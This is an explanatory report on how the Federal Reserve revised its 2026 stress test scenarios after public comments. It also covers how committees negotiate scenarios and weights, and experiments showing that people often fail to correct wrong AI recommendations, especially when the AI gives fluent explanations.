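The Fed added details to the final documentation on how it sets these paths, which it had not published before. It also corrected an error that a commenter had spotted in one equation, where a plus sign should have been a minus. According to the Board, the working model had the right sign, so the correction changed no figures.

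GDP falls by 4.6% in the final scenario. The Board's reply contains no calculation that leads from 4.1% to 4.8%, so a sceptic would have to rerun the model with the added details to check the explanation. But the objection forced the Fed to disclose two assumptions that affect the result, which is probably more useful to outsiders than a small change in the GDP figure.

### Two changes to the market shock

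The commenters' clearest success concerned agency pass-through securities, which are pools of mortgages whose payments go to investors. Traders can buy these pools through "to-be-announced" (TBA) contracts, in which the seller chooses the exact pool later. An owner who can deliver a pool into a TBA contract has little reason to sell it for less than the contract is worth.

The proposed shock widened the spread on all pass-through securities by 46.4 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) but the spread on TBA contracts by only 34.9. A wider spread means a lower price, so some deliverable pools would have become cheaper than the contracts they could settle. The trade groups asked the Fed to treat deliverable pools separately or reduce the shock.

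The Board agreed and gave deliverable pools the TBA figure. It had no precise data on how many of the banks' pools were deliverable, so it assumed 90% on the basis of academic papers and market reports. The final average shock was 37.4 basis points, which implies a shock of about 60 for the other 10%:

0.9 × 34.9 + 0.1 × 60 = 37.4

In the other, much larger change, the Board cut the rise in oil prices from 77% to 27.9% and reduced the shocks to some other commodities, including gold and aluminium. The trade groups had complained generally that the market shock combined movements that had never occurred together, but they had not asked for a smaller oil shock. The Board defended its overall approach but accepted that a 77% rise in oil fitted poorly with the 3.5-point widening in the BBB spread. It noted that a widening of that size in the 2008 crisis had come with a rise in oil prices of just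 over 20%.

The Board says the smaller commodity shocks don't materially affect the scenario's overall severity, but it gives no loss figures in its reply to support this. The effect probably differs among the eight trading banks, since a rise in oil prices hurts some trading positions and benefits others.

### How much discretion is left?

The trade groups' broadest complaint was that staff can still set a shock at almost any level. The market shock model uses verbal categories, each covering a range of percentiles. A "large" upward shock, for instance, lies between the 95th and 99th percentiles of past data. The letter applied the Fed's published method to an index of the cost of insuring corporate debt:

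| Percentile chosen | Shock (basis points) |
|---|---|
| 94th (close to the Fed's proposal) | 123 |
| 97th | 214 |
| 98th | 293 |
| 99th | 468 |

The shock more than doubles between the 97th and 99th percentiles, but its label stays the same. Soleimani found a similar problem in AI-generated scenarios, where the word "severe" was almost no guide to how far growth fell.

The Board replied that it needs a range so that it can respond to market conditions and banks' trading positions, and keep the shocks consistent with each other. It explained why it wants room to choose, but not how it settled on any particular shock. It changed nothing on this point and left the wider question of discretion to a later rule.

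### Which changes came from the comments?

Several figures changed between October and February because newer data moved the starting point. *Final notice adopting the final 2026 stress test scenarios* (Aiken, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a staff memo to the Board, separates these updates from the revisions to the scenario itself. It lists only two revisions, both to the market shock.

| Variable | Proposed | Final | Reason for the change |
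|---|---|---|---|
| Oil price (market shock) | +77% | +27.9% | Comments on coherence |
| Pass-through spread (market shock) | +46.4 basis points | +37.4 basis points | Comment on deliverable pools |
| Share prices | −54% | −58% | Newer data |
| Rise in BBB spread | 4.4 points | 4.7 points | Newer data |
| Commercial property prices | −40% | −39% | Newer data |
| House prices | −29% | −30% | Newer data |
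| GDP | −4.8% | −4.6% | Newer data |
| Peak unemployment | 10% | 10% | No change |

Without the last column, a reader could easily mistake the smaller fall in GDP for a concession to the banks. The larger fall in share prices follows from a formula in the proposed guides, though it might look like a rebuff to the trade groups, which had complained that the proposed fall was too fast. Under the formula, share prices fall by 50% plus half of their rise over the previous year, with a maximum fall of 60%, so a fall of 58% implies that prices had risen by about 16%.

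An organisation that revises its own scenarios should likewise separate changes based on new data from changes made in response to objections. It can update the draft with the new data first, save that version, and then decide on the objections.

The comments that asked for a milder recession did not change the recession in the scenario. The successful objections were that parts of the market shock were inconsistent with each other, and the most precise one, about the pools, included a proposed remedy. One case can't show that this approach usually works better. The Board may also have conceded these points because it gave up little by doing so.

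### Scrutiny or a leaked exam?

The main argument for inviting comments is that banks should be able to see and question the reasoning behind a scenario that helps set a legal requirement they must meet. The Board also expects openness to increase confidence that the test is fair. The 2026 exercise provides some evidence that comments improve the work, since outsiders found an inconsistency between two prices, a gap in the documentation and a wrong sign.

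Better Markets' letter *Request for Comment on Scenarios for the Board's 2026 Supervisory Stress Test* (2025) argues against letting banks contest the scenarios, because each bank will object to whatever would cause it the largest losses and demand extra justification for anything that departs from past recessions. The scenarios would then become milder and more repetitive, and miss the risks that nobody has prepared for. Banks could predict the test and arrange their business to pass it, and the results would falsely reassure the public.

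The public record supports only part of this. The Board reduced the market shock but did not soften the recession. Better Markets also argues that the Fed had already weakened its proposal because it expected the banks to object. The comments and replies can't show whether that happened, because they cover only the period after the proposal was made. The share price formula does support the worry about predictability, since a bank could use it to estimate that part of next year's test from a stock index.

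Banks also had time to prepare, because the proposed scenarios came out 68 days before 31 December 2025, the date of the balance sheets used in the test. A bank could have sold some of the assets that did worst in the scenario and bought them back in January. Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, acknowledged that early publication could encourage banks to adjust their balance sheets, according to FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*.

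The Fed asked for views on moving the scenario's starting date to 30 September. If the balance-sheet date moved with it and the scenarios still came out in October, banks would no longer see them before the balance-sheet date. They could still guess what the scenarios would contain.

### The capital buffers and the new rules

The Federal Reserve (2026) released the final scenarios on 4 February 2026 and announced that banks' existing buffers would stay in place until 2027, when it could calculate new ones with models that took public comments into account. Cook said this freeze reduced the risk of banks gaming the 2026 test, because a better result would not immediately lower their capital requirements. The freeze also makes 2026 a weak guide to later years, when a bank that adjusts its balance sheet in time may get a smaller buffer.

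On 30 September 2026 the Board made the process permanent. It voted 6–1 for rules that require it to seek comments on the scenarios and models every year, as Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, reported. TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade de teste*, a Brazilian news report, describes two other changes:

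- The trading banks will face two market shocks each year, and the Fed will count whichever causes a bank the larger loss. This should make it harder to prepare for the test by guarding against a single set of price movements.
- From 2028, the Fed will base each buffer on the average of a bank's last two test results. The Fed expects the rules together to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing the total.

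Michael Barr, a Fed governor, opposed the rules. He warned that they would significantly weaken the test and leave the Fed relying on results that lack credibility.

Better Markets had also predicted that publishing the whole design process would give banks more grounds to sue, but so far the opposite has happened. *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul* (Hill, 2026) reported on 3 December that the trade groups were abandoning their case, though they could still sue over a future scenario.

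### If a language model had drafted it

The dispute over GDP would be much harder if a language model had generated the scenario. The trade groups could run the published equations, get 4.1% and show that something was missing. A language model has no short list of equations to check, and it may give different answers to the same prompt, as GPT did in Soleimani's repeated runs. A gap of 0.7 points could therefore be chance, and outsiders couldn't tell whether staff had adjusted the figure. The Fed would have to publish the saved output and the results of many repeated runs, and outsiders would need access to the same version of the model.

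Commenters would also find it harder to argue about staff discretion, because staff could influence the result in ways that leave less trace than choosing a percentile, such as rewording the prompt or generating fifty scenarios and picking the one they liked. Commenters would need the full audit trail to see how much discretion staff had used.

When commenters questioned the combination of oil prices and credit spreads, the Fed could point to its method and to past crises. If a language model had generated the scenario, its explanation would not substitute for either, so staff would have to find the historical evidence themselves.

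The disputes over the BBB spread and the mortgage pools would hardly change. People don't need to know what produced the figures to compare a proposed spread with the 2008 spread, or to notice that a pool shouldn't be worth less than the contract it can settle.

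## Who decides what goes into the scenario?

The trade groups argued with the Federal Reserve in public letters. Inside an organisation, colleagues usually settle a scenario in meetings and phone calls that leave few records, so most of what is known comes from interviews with the people involved. These studies covered economic forecasts, banks' risk models and a central bank's stress tests, all produced without a language model. There is much less research on groups that use generative AI, but the older studies are still useful because a committee that receives an AI-generated scenario also has to decide whose objections to accept and what to do when the evidence fits more than one answer.

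### How five economists agree on a forecast

Reichmann (2013), in *Epistemic participation*, draws on 35 interviews with forecasters and the people who use their work to describe how three institutes in Austria and Germany produce their economic forecasts. The forecasters told Reichmann that a computer model is only where they start, though a reader could easily take the published forecast for the model's output because it is mostly tables of numbers.

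In a typical institute, five economists share the forecasting. Four cover public finance, the labour market, inflation and foreign trade, and the fifth covers the economy as a whole. Each prepares a separate forecast from models and from what contacts have told them. They then meet to look for contradictions, recalculate separately and meet again, repeating this for two to three weeks. They call the process *Rundrechnung*, which roughly means calculating until the result is round. One economist said, "We are the model!" and another admitted that they "cut off the corners" to make the figures fit.

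Once the institute has a draft, its staff also discuss it with ministries, the central bank, unions and employers' groups. About a week before publication, around ten senior policy makers check the draft for plausibility, and the institute can still revise it. A few hours before publication, 40 to 50 people see the final version, but by then it is too late to change it.

These meetings settle less than an outsider might think. A member of one interest group told Reichmann that the people consulted earlier just nod while the others watch. Anyone who wants a different figure has to ask for it weeks before, perhaps over coffee or after a football match. If a risk committee works the same way, its minutes will record members' agreement without the earlier conversations that changed the scenario.

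Unlike a scenario committee, the economists have to end up with one forecast, so they remove combinations that don't fit together. One gave the example of rising prices alongside a collapse in production, and said the group would then have different scenarios in mind that it could not combine. Removing such combinations makes sense for a forecast, but it would be a bad habit in scenario work. In the earlier bank example, the validator found that a recession with high inflation was missing. A committee can keep both views as separate scenarios.

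### When the data fit both sides

More evidence doesn't always settle the argument. In *Economic Models and Policy Advice*, Evans (1999) followed seven economists whom the British government appointed to a public panel after the pound was forced out of the European Exchange Rate Mechanism in September 1992. All seven regularly made forecasts using quantitative models. At their first meeting, in February 1993, their growth forecasts for that year ranged from 0.2% to 2.0%.

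The panel disagreed mainly about unemployment, which had risen in each recession and never fallen all the way back. Most members explained this by "hysteresis", the idea that recessions do lasting damage because the long-term unemployed lose skills and stop competing for jobs. They therefore expected inflation to pick up once unemployment fell below 2 to 2.5 million. Patrick Minford, an economist at Liverpool University, blamed bad monetary policy instead and thought unemployment could fall to about 1 million.

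Both sides could explain the same figures. Andrew Sentance, of the Confederation of British Industry, pointed out that unemployment of more than 3 million had barely held inflation down in the 1980s. Minford replied that wages had grown only moderately even when unemployment fell to 1.6 million, which should not have happened if the lasting damage were real.

A statistical test didn't help much either. In the simplest version, unemployment in one period equals a number *a* times unemployment in the period before, plus other influences. If *a* is 1, a recession's effect never fades. If *a* is 0.9, an extra million unemployed shrinks to 900,000 after one period and to about 350,000 after ten. Estimates put *a* below 1, so unemployment fell back after recessions, but slowly. Minford took this as evidence against hysteresis in its strong form. Its supporters could answer that the slow recovery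 still needed explaining.

Evans describes the problem as an "experimenters' regress", an idea from the sociology of science. The economists needed the right model to interpret the data correctly, but they could only tell which model was right by interpreting the data correctly. At the end of 1993, with a year of new figures available, none of them felt a need to make major changes to their model or their view of future growth.

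The choice also had political consequences. Five of the seven wanted the state to retrain the long-term unemployed, while Minford preferred to leave training to the market. The government accepted the panel's advice on reducing public debt but not the more radical labour market proposals. Evans argues that values and politics decided the questions that the models couldn't resolve, and that this is acceptable if people can see it happening.

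The panel's reports made this partly visible. Each report had a shared summary followed by seven individual submissions, in which members gave their own forecasts and reasons. The summaries tended to stress agreement, so readers had to go to the submissions to learn how much the members disagreed. A risk committee could use the same format and attach a page from each member who disagrees with the chosen scenario.

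### How five percentage points become £10 million

A committee that keeps two or three scenarios has to decide how much each one counts. Banks do this when they set aside money for loans that may go bad. The international accounting standard IFRS 9 requires this amount, called a provision, to reflect several possible futures weighted by their probability.

Suppose a bank would lose £100 million in a mild scenario, £140 million in a moderate one and £300 million in a severe one. With weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, the provision is:

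0.5 × 100 + 0.3 × 140 + 0.2 × 300 = 50 + 42 + 60 = £152 million

The table shows what happens when the committee makes small changes.

| Change | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Provision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original draft | 50% | 30% | 20% | £152 million |
| Five points from mild to severe | 45% | 30% | 25% | £162 million |
| Five points from mild to moderate | 45% | 35% | 20% | £154 million |
| Five points from severe to mild | 55% | 30% | 15% | £142 million |
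| Five points from mild to severe, with the severe loss cut to £260 million | 45% | 30% | 25% | £152 million |

Moving five percentage points of weight from the mildest scenario to the worst adds £10 million to the weighted loss, which is 5% of the £200 million difference between the two scenarios' losses. Moving them to the moderate scenario instead adds only £2 million. Members told that "the weights moved by five points" therefore can't work out the effect until they know which scenario gained the points.

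In the last row, the committee gives the severe scenario more weight but then agrees to make it less severe, and the provision returns to £152 million. A member who loses the argument over weights can therefore reverse the increase in the provision by arguing for a milder scenario. Each change may look reasonable in the minutes, so the committee should see their combined effect.

Increasing the provision reduces this year's pre-tax profit by the same amount, so a manager whose bonus depends on profit has a reason to call 25% excessive. But a finance director who expects a poor year may welcome a large provision now, since the bank can release part of it later if the losses don't come.

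Nobody can easily prove that either side is wrong, because it takes many years of data to distinguish a 20% chance from a 25% one. The committee can at least agree on the scenarios and weights before anyone calculates the provision. It can also decide in advance what evidence, such as three months of rising arrears, would justify changing them, and ask members to declare whether their pay depends on the result. Experienced bankers will still guess which way the provision will move, but they will find it harder to work backwards from a profit target.

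### The first draft and the range of debate

The original weights matter even if the committee changes them. Suppose members rarely move the severe scenario's weight by more than five points, and offset any change in the mild scenario. If the draft gives the severe scenario 20%, the provision will usually end up between £142 million and £162 million. If the draft had instead given the severe scenario 30% and the mild one 40%, the range would have been £162 million to £182 million. The same committee, reviewing the same loans, would reach a different result because an analyst or a language model had put different weights in the first draft.

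The earlier bank example had the same problem. The analyst had raised the model's 10% fall in office values to 30%, so the head of property lending had to argue for a smaller fall. If the analyst had left the figure at 10%, the head of lending could have kept quiet, and the chief risk officer would have had to persuade the committee to raise it to 40%.

*Exploring collaborative decision-making* (Hao, Demir and Eyers, 2024) reviews earlier studies in which a dominant first opinion pulled a group's judgement towards it, whether or not the opinion was sound. Groups tend to resist this pull better than individuals do on intellectual tasks, but discussion alone gives less protection when a question has no definitive answer, such as how much weight to give a hypothetical recession.

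The draft's author can also influence which disagreements get attention. Reichmann describes a European association in which forecasting institutes from about 20 countries meet twice a year. Before each meeting, one institute sends the others a questionnaire and summarises their answers in a report, which the group then discusses for up to two days. If the summary plays down a disagreement, the group may spend its time on other topics.

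As in FutureSlam, members can write down their own answers, here the weights and the severity they expect, before they see the draft. The chair can then show all the answers next to the model's. This shows how far apart members were before the draft gave them a common starting point, though it won't make anyone's judgement better informed.

### Who prepares the committee's papers

Committees rarely look at a model directly. Someone decides which results to show them and how much trust the results deserve. In *From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count*, Mikes (2011) studied this work at seven banks between 2001 and 2010. She conducted 75 interviews at two banks, which she calls Fraser Bank and Goethebank, and 53 at the other five, labelled A to E.

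The banks used similar risk models but treated the results differently. At Fraser and Banks A, B and C, risk officers tried to measure as much as possible and regarded the numbers as close to the true risk. Mikes calls this "quantitative enthusiasm". At Goethebank and Banks D and E, they treated the numbers as signs of a trend and relied more on experience and discussion, an approach she calls "quantitative scepticism".

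These attitudes affected what senior managers heard from the risk department.

| Bank | What the risk officers brought to senior managers | What they left to others |
|---|---|---|
| Bank A | Changes in expected losses, product by product | Scenarios with major changes in the environment |
| Bank B | Trends in measured risks and the use of capital | Strategy, including what to buy or sell |
| Bank C | Up-to-date figures on the largest exposures | Operational risk |
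| Goethebank | The dangers they thought most serious, measurable or not | Measuring the performance of business units |

Bank A's chief risk officer thought that scenarios of major change were a matter for the chief executive and the board. The board would therefore have had to think of such a scenario without help from the department that knew most about the bank's risks. After the 2008 crisis, Bank B's head of risk methods told Mikes that the models hadn't failed and that people had lacked the imagination to ask what could go wrong. The same person said that even suggesting a change of course to the board was "not my job". Both banks suffered significant losses in the crisis.

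At Goethebank, the chief risk officer set the agenda for the board's monthly risk committee and used it to raise questions about strategy. In the group's insurance business, the risk committee's schedules allowed 15 to 30 minutes for quantitative analysis and 45 to 90 minutes for special issues that nobody could quantify. This gave people much more time to discuss an unfamiliar scenario.

Scepticism about numbers can also be costly. In 2002, Goethebank's risk staff noticed a worsening trend in the insurance division's share portfolio, but managers acted only after the losses had reached the accounts. Mikes didn't compare the seven banks' losses in a way that would show which culture works better, and seven banks would be too few to settle it. But her cases show that a good warning is of little use to people who don't trust the kind of evidence behind it.

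An analyst who cuts thirty-four AI drafts to five has the same sort of influence as these risk officers. The analyst's idea of the job matters as much as skill. Someone who thinks the job is to remove duplicates may discard a strange draft that another would put at the top of the agenda. Before generation starts, the committee should tell the analyst whether it wants the most typical scenarios, the most damaging or the hardest to explain.

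Machine learning may push organisations towards the enthusiasts' approach. *Model Talk*, an interview study of people who build and use models for automated securities trading, concludes that complex machine-learning models are displacing human judgement there. It also describes more sceptical ways of working, including one in which people question a model early on. However, traders get constant feedback from prices, which a committee discussing a hypothetical recession lacks.

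### When a business unit doesn't like its number

In Mikes's account of Fraser Bank, a calculation threatened a powerful part of the organisation. The bank used economic capital, an estimate of the capital needed to cover losses in an extremely bad year. A central team divided this capital among the business units. The team believed that the existing method understated the risk some units were taking, so it proposed a new one.

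The fastest-growing unit, which also made the largest profit, said its share under the new method was unacceptably high. In the two-year fight that followed, the unit's experts complained that nobody else used the method and accused the team's leader of pursuing a personal vendetta. The leader had presented the method at industry conferences as leading edge and couldn't understand why this didn't persuade people inside the bank. Eventually the leader and the team left the bank.

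The bank still held a growing amount of capital that it hadn't assigned to any unit, and senior planners worried that investors would ask why. The bank appointed a new team leader, a physicist who had worked in the unit that won the fight, and set up a steering committee with the group's risk and finance directors and representatives of the most powerful units. They chose a method of roughly average sophistication for the industry. It increased every unit's capital without radically changing any unit's position, and everyone approved it in November 2002.

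Managers cared because a higher capital figure reduced their unit's profit after the bank's charge for capital, and by 2007 Fraser's pay schemes depended primarily on growth in that profit. Suppose a unit earns £100 million and the bank charges it 10% a year for the capital it uses. With £500 million of capital, its profit after the charge is £50 million. If a new method raises the capital to £700 million, the profit falls to £30 million, although the unit's loans have not changed.

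A harsher scenario can have the same effect as a new method, so it could provoke the same fight. The defeated team may have been right about the risk, but Mikes's study doesn't establish that. The team's technical expertise wasn't enough to overcome the objections of the fast-growing unit, whose size and profits gave it influence. The compromise, however, gave the bank a number that people used, whereas the team's method had ended in deadlock.

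Formal authority can change who has influence over a decision. At Bank E, the risk department had to approve every large corporate loan, so its staff could ask awkward questions before the bank was committed. One of them turned down a profitable sugar company because its survival depended on government subsidies. The subsidies later ended and the company failed. A risk officer told this story as an example of a good decision, and it doesn't show how many sound loans the department rejected. The right to refuse was still an advantage, because the officer didn't have to win over the colleagues who wanted the deal.

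Pressure to soften a scenario also varies over time. A senior risk officer at Bank D described "condition creep", in which terms that were unthinkable two years earlier gradually become acceptable during a boom. Local managers are paid for results, and nobody rewards them for being the first to hold back. A committee can guard against this creep by comparing each year's severe scenario with the one from five years ago as well as last year's, because several small reductions may each look harmless.

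### Does a story keep people honest?

Central banks have tried to limit this sort of bargaining by requiring a narrative. For *Narrating imagined crises*, Coombs (2022) interviewed 23 people about the Bank of England's stress tests between 2016 and 2020, including regulators, risk managers and economists at commercial banks. One had sat on a scenario committee where people would say, "let's move that rate a point," and thought such a change needed more analysis.

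Coombs argues that a narrative limits this tinkering, because members have to say what could cause the events in the scenario, and a change that doesn't fit the story is harder to justify. The story also lets them ask whether the scenario is the right one to examine, which is difficult with a table of figures. The commercial banks have to explain their results in a narrative too. One bank's head of stress testing recalled sending a European regulator a spreadsheet and some simple documents in 2011, and the Bank of England 50 megabytes of Word files in 2014.

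This safeguard probably weakens when a language model writes the story. A committee member who wanted to move a rate by a point used to have to find a plausible reason, or persuade a colleague to write one, but a model can produce a fluent reason for either figure in seconds. Soleimani's scenarios had detailed explanations, yet how severe they sounded was only loosely related to the fall in growth. A committee that wants the story to limit its discretion should agree on the cause before it asks for numbers, and not change it because someone dislikes the result.

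A scenario can also serve the interests of whoever writes it, including public interests. In 2018, the Bank of England adjusted the consumer credit losses in its stress scenario because it was worried about a build-up of that credit. A senior policymaker told Coombs that the aim was for banks to take the scenario into account when planning their capital. For example, if a scenario raises the assumed loss on £10 billion of card lending from 5% to 8%, the bank's projected losses rise by £300 million, which gives it a reason to lend elsewhere.

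A former treasurer of a large bank confirmed that stress tests influenced lending plans, and was uneasy about a regulator judging which business was good or bad. The Bank of England says that by publishing a scenario it at least explains what it wants banks to withstand. That defence is reasonable as long as the purpose is disclosed. If a company's risk department makes a scenario harsher because it wants less property lending, the committee should know the reason, so that it does not mistake the figure for a neutral estimate.

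### Can AI be the neutral party?

Hao and colleagues discuss using AI as a neutral adjudicator that keeps a group from drifting towards its shared biases. They tested generative AI in four group decisions at three international organisations. They recorded how the groups decided without it, then introduced it and compared the results. They report that it reduced mental effort and the influence of mental shortcuts, especially when people faced an unfamiliar problem and too much information. They also found a risk of over-reliance and a lack of creativity suited to the context.

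The results are encouraging for preparation and fact-finding, but they are weak evidence that AI can settle a dispute. The researchers recruited the organisations through their own LinkedIn network and interviewed 14 experts. They didn't randomly assign groups to work with or without AI, and a before-and-after comparison can't easily separate the effect of AI from the effect of practice. The study also looked at group decisions in general, not the review of AI-generated scenarios.

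Neutrality is the harder problem, because whoever writes the prompt can largely determine how severe the scenario is and so influence the adjudicator. The head of property lending could ask a model why a 30% fall in office values is excessive, the chief risk officer could ask why it is too mild, and both would probably get a persuasive answer. If a committee wants to use AI in a dispute, both sides should agree on the prompt first, and everyone should see the full answer.

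### Local knowledge or self-interest?

Reichmann views negotiation favourably. Policy makers know what they plan to do, and businesses know what their customers are ordering, often before it appears in the data. A forecaster who talks to them should therefore have information that the model lacks. Reichmann argues that forecasters benefit most from these contacts, and rejects the suspicion that the contacts mainly let politicians order the forecasts they want.

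The evidence for this is mostly the participants' own accounts. The institutes get part of their funding from ministries, unions and interest groups, and the person who assured Reichmann that such groups don't influence the results was a member of an interest group. Reichmann didn't compare the negotiated forecasts with the models' original drafts, so his study can't show whether the discussions made the figures more accurate.

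The Fraser Bank case supports a more suspicious view. The business unit raised a technical objection, but it also attacked the team leader's motives, and it stood to gain from winning. The bank then adopted a method that every powerful unit could accept. Someone who believes that evidence should decide would see this as a failure, even though it ended in unanimous agreement.

These views are hard to separate in practice because the same person often has both the knowledge and the interest. The head of property lending in the earlier example knows the tenants better than anyone else on the committee and has £2 billion of new loans at stake. Excluding that person would remove the bias, but also their knowledge of the tenants.

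It is better to ask for the knowledge in a form that others can check. The committee cannot check "a 30% fall is absurd", but it can compare "most of our tenants have leases that run for another eight years" with the contracts. The risk officer who wants a 40% fall in the scenario should have to meet the same standard, because a cautious person can exaggerate too.

The committee can also look at each member's record. If the head of lending has raised twelve objections in three years and all twelve would have reduced the projected losses, the next one deserves a closer look. It may still be correct, since local knowledge could point in one direction for a while, but the committee should ask what evidence would have led the head of lending to argue for a harsher scenario.

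Some disagreements will remain after all of this, as the one about unemployment did in 1993. A compromise may then be the worst choice. If half the committee expects interest rates to fall in a recession and the other half expects them to rise, a scenario with flat rates doesn't test the bank against either danger. The committee can instead keep both scenarios, and the members who choose the weights can sign them.

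## Do reviewers catch the model's errors?

A committee can only argue about flaws that someone has noticed. In recent experiments, people shown an AI system's wrong answer often failed to correct it, and a well-written explanation sometimes made them more likely to accept it. These experiments used funding applications, logic questions, loans and a business case, not AI-generated scenarios. Most had an answer key or an expert benchmark, which a scenario lacks.

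### Why a detailed story is hard to doubt

A story becomes less probable with every event its author adds. The probability that two events both happen is:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

The probability of B given A can't be more than 1, so A and B together can't be more probable than A alone. Suppose a bank's risk staff estimate a 10% chance of a recession next year. If there is a recession, they estimate a 30% chance that office values fall by a quarter, and if both happen, a 40% chance that two regional lenders fail.

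- Recession: 10%
- Recession and falling office values: 0.10 × 0.30 = 3%
- Recession, falling office values and failing lenders: 0.03 × 0.40 = 1.2%

The full story may still sound the most convincing of the three, because each event seems to explain the next. Rating the longer story as more probable is a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known demonstration in 1983. They described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination, and asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

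Critics reply that the students may have taken "bank teller" to mean one who isn't a feminist, which would make their answer reasonable. Another experiment in the same paper is harder to explain that way and is closer to scenario work. Professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A separate group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The average estimate for the invasion and suspension together was more than three times as high as for the suspension alone. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break that they had apparently not thought of themselves.

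A story is also more persuasive when it fits facts the reader already knows. In *Narrative Persuasion*, Barron and Fries (2024) had some participants propose explanations of objective information to others. The explanations shifted people's beliefs, and a key reason was how well they fitted the facts. The proposers anticipated this and tailored their explanations to the facts. A language model given official projections and recent headlines can easily write a recession scenario that fits both, so a good fit with today's economy is weak evidence that the invented part is sound.

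An improbable scenario can still be useful, because its detail helps managers see what they would have to do. The fallacy matters when a committee chooses between scenarios or sets their weights. A weight of 20% has to represent a family of similar outcomes, such as recessions in which office values fall sharply, rather than one exact story with its quarterly figures. Members who set the weight while reading the full story may set it too high. They could agree on a one-sentence description of the family and weight that before they read the narrative.

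### Written reasons in a real funding round

In the experiment closest to scenario review, people reviewed funding applications. They had many texts to read, little time, and no objectively right answer for some of their judgements. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (*The Narrative AI Advantage?*) ran the experiment in 2024 with MIT Solve, a programme that funds social ventures. The 228 reviewers were 72 staff, judges and other affiliates of the programme and 156 students and recent graduates. They made 3,002 decisions on 48 applications, drawn at random from the 531 submitted to a health challenge.

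Each reviewer worked under two of three conditions: without AI, with GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject the application, or with the recommendation and written reasons for it. A timer counted down two and a half minutes per application. Some criteria were factual, such as whether a prototype existed, while others were matters of opinion, such as whether the application was good enough to send to an outside judge.

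| Share of decisions | No AI | Recommendation only | Recommendation with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI overall | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Agreed when the AI said pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Agreed when the AI rejected on facts | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Agreed when the AI rejected on opinion | 24% | 44% | 56% |

In the "no AI" column, reviewers couldn't see the recommendation, so the figures show how often they reached the same decision as GPT-4 on their own. The recommendation by itself had the largest effect. Adding the reasons made a clear difference only when GPT-4 rejected an application on a matter of opinion, and it raised agreement in those cases by a further 12 percentage points. The programme's own experts followed these rejections about as often as the students did.

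A conference version of the study, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues' *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), gives the overall effect as "19% more likely to align". According to the table, this is a rise of 19 percentage points, from 54% to 73%, or a relative increase of about a third.

Greater agreement with GPT-4 helps only if GPT-4 is right, so the researchers compared the decisions with independent experts' assessments of the applications. In the 2025 version, both groups with AI did better than the group without it, but the written reasons brought no further improvement. According to the latest version's abstract, which the innovation research group TECHNIS published for a seminar in November 2026, recommendations alone improved decisions but recommendations with reasons did not. Reviewers who read the reasons followed too many of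 GPT-4's recommendations to reject, and so turned away applications that the experts would have let through.

The same abstract reports that the reasons suppressed "productive overrides". Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes these as cases where a person correctly spots a flawed recommendation and departs from it. The abstract doesn't give the size of this effect, so a bank can't use the result to estimate how many justified overrides it would lose.

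When GPT-4 rejected an application on factual grounds and gave reasons, reviewers who made more mouse clicks in the material were more likely to overrule it. Each 2.7-fold increase in clicks was associated with 33% higher odds that the reviewer would pass the application. This doesn't prove that looking harder caused the overrides, because reviewers who already disagreed with GPT-4 may have clicked more to find support for their view.

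For scenarios, the result applies most directly when a second AI system recommends which drafts to discard. "Nobody would find this believable" is an opinion, and reviewers were most easily swayed by opinion-based reasons for rejection. The strange drafts that planners often value most are therefore at risk. An analyst could decide on each draft with the AI's reasons hidden, then read the reasons only for drafts where the analyst and the AI disagree.

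The result applies less well to a scenario's own written rationale, because the model has written both the proposal and the case for it. The MIT Solve reviewers could compare an applicant's text with GPT-4's. A validator with a day to spend would probably also resist weak reasons better than someone with 150 seconds. Newer models write at least as fluently as GPT-4, so its age is no reason to expect a smaller effect.

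### When an explanation helps

Explanations don't always make people more gullible. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared two kinds of problem. For both, they chose questions so that the AI was right six times out of ten, then counted how often people accepted its right answers and corrected its wrong ones.

Explanations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet did little good when people had to work out the missing panel in a visual pattern. People who read them accepted 84.2% of the right answers but corrected only 16.2% of the wrong ones. Another group, which saw the probability a specialised puzzle model assigned to each option, corrected 37.5% of the wrong answers. Each group had only 20 people, so the difference could be due to chance. Those who read the explanations still rated their understanding at 4.10 out of 5.

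Logic questions from the American law school admission test gave a very different result. The AI here was ChatGPT-5.

| Shown beside the AI's answer | Accepted when right | Corrected when wrong | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| The AI's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

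Only the people who read the AI's explanation scored higher than the 60% the AI scored alone, and even they missed more than half of its errors.

The contrast probably arises because some explanations are easier to check than others. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an earlier reading comprehension experiment in which people tended to accept the AI's answer when checking its explanation took as much work as doing the exercise. People engage more with an explanation when it is simpler than the task. A reader can check each step of a verbal argument against the question on the page, but checking a verbal account of a visual pattern means going back to the pattern and doing most of the work there.

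A scenario contains both kinds of material. "Tenants leave, so landlords default, so regional lenders stop lending" is a verbal argument, and an explanation may help a reviewer find the weak step. A fall of 4 points in growth is more like the visual puzzle, because the paragraph beside the number doesn't contain the calculation that would justify it. In Soleimani's experiment, the explanation for the visual puzzle had little connection to the answer. The model's prose should therefore help reviewers more in checking the mechanism than in checking the size of the shock. This is an inference from logic questions with an answer key, and nobody has tested it on scenarios.

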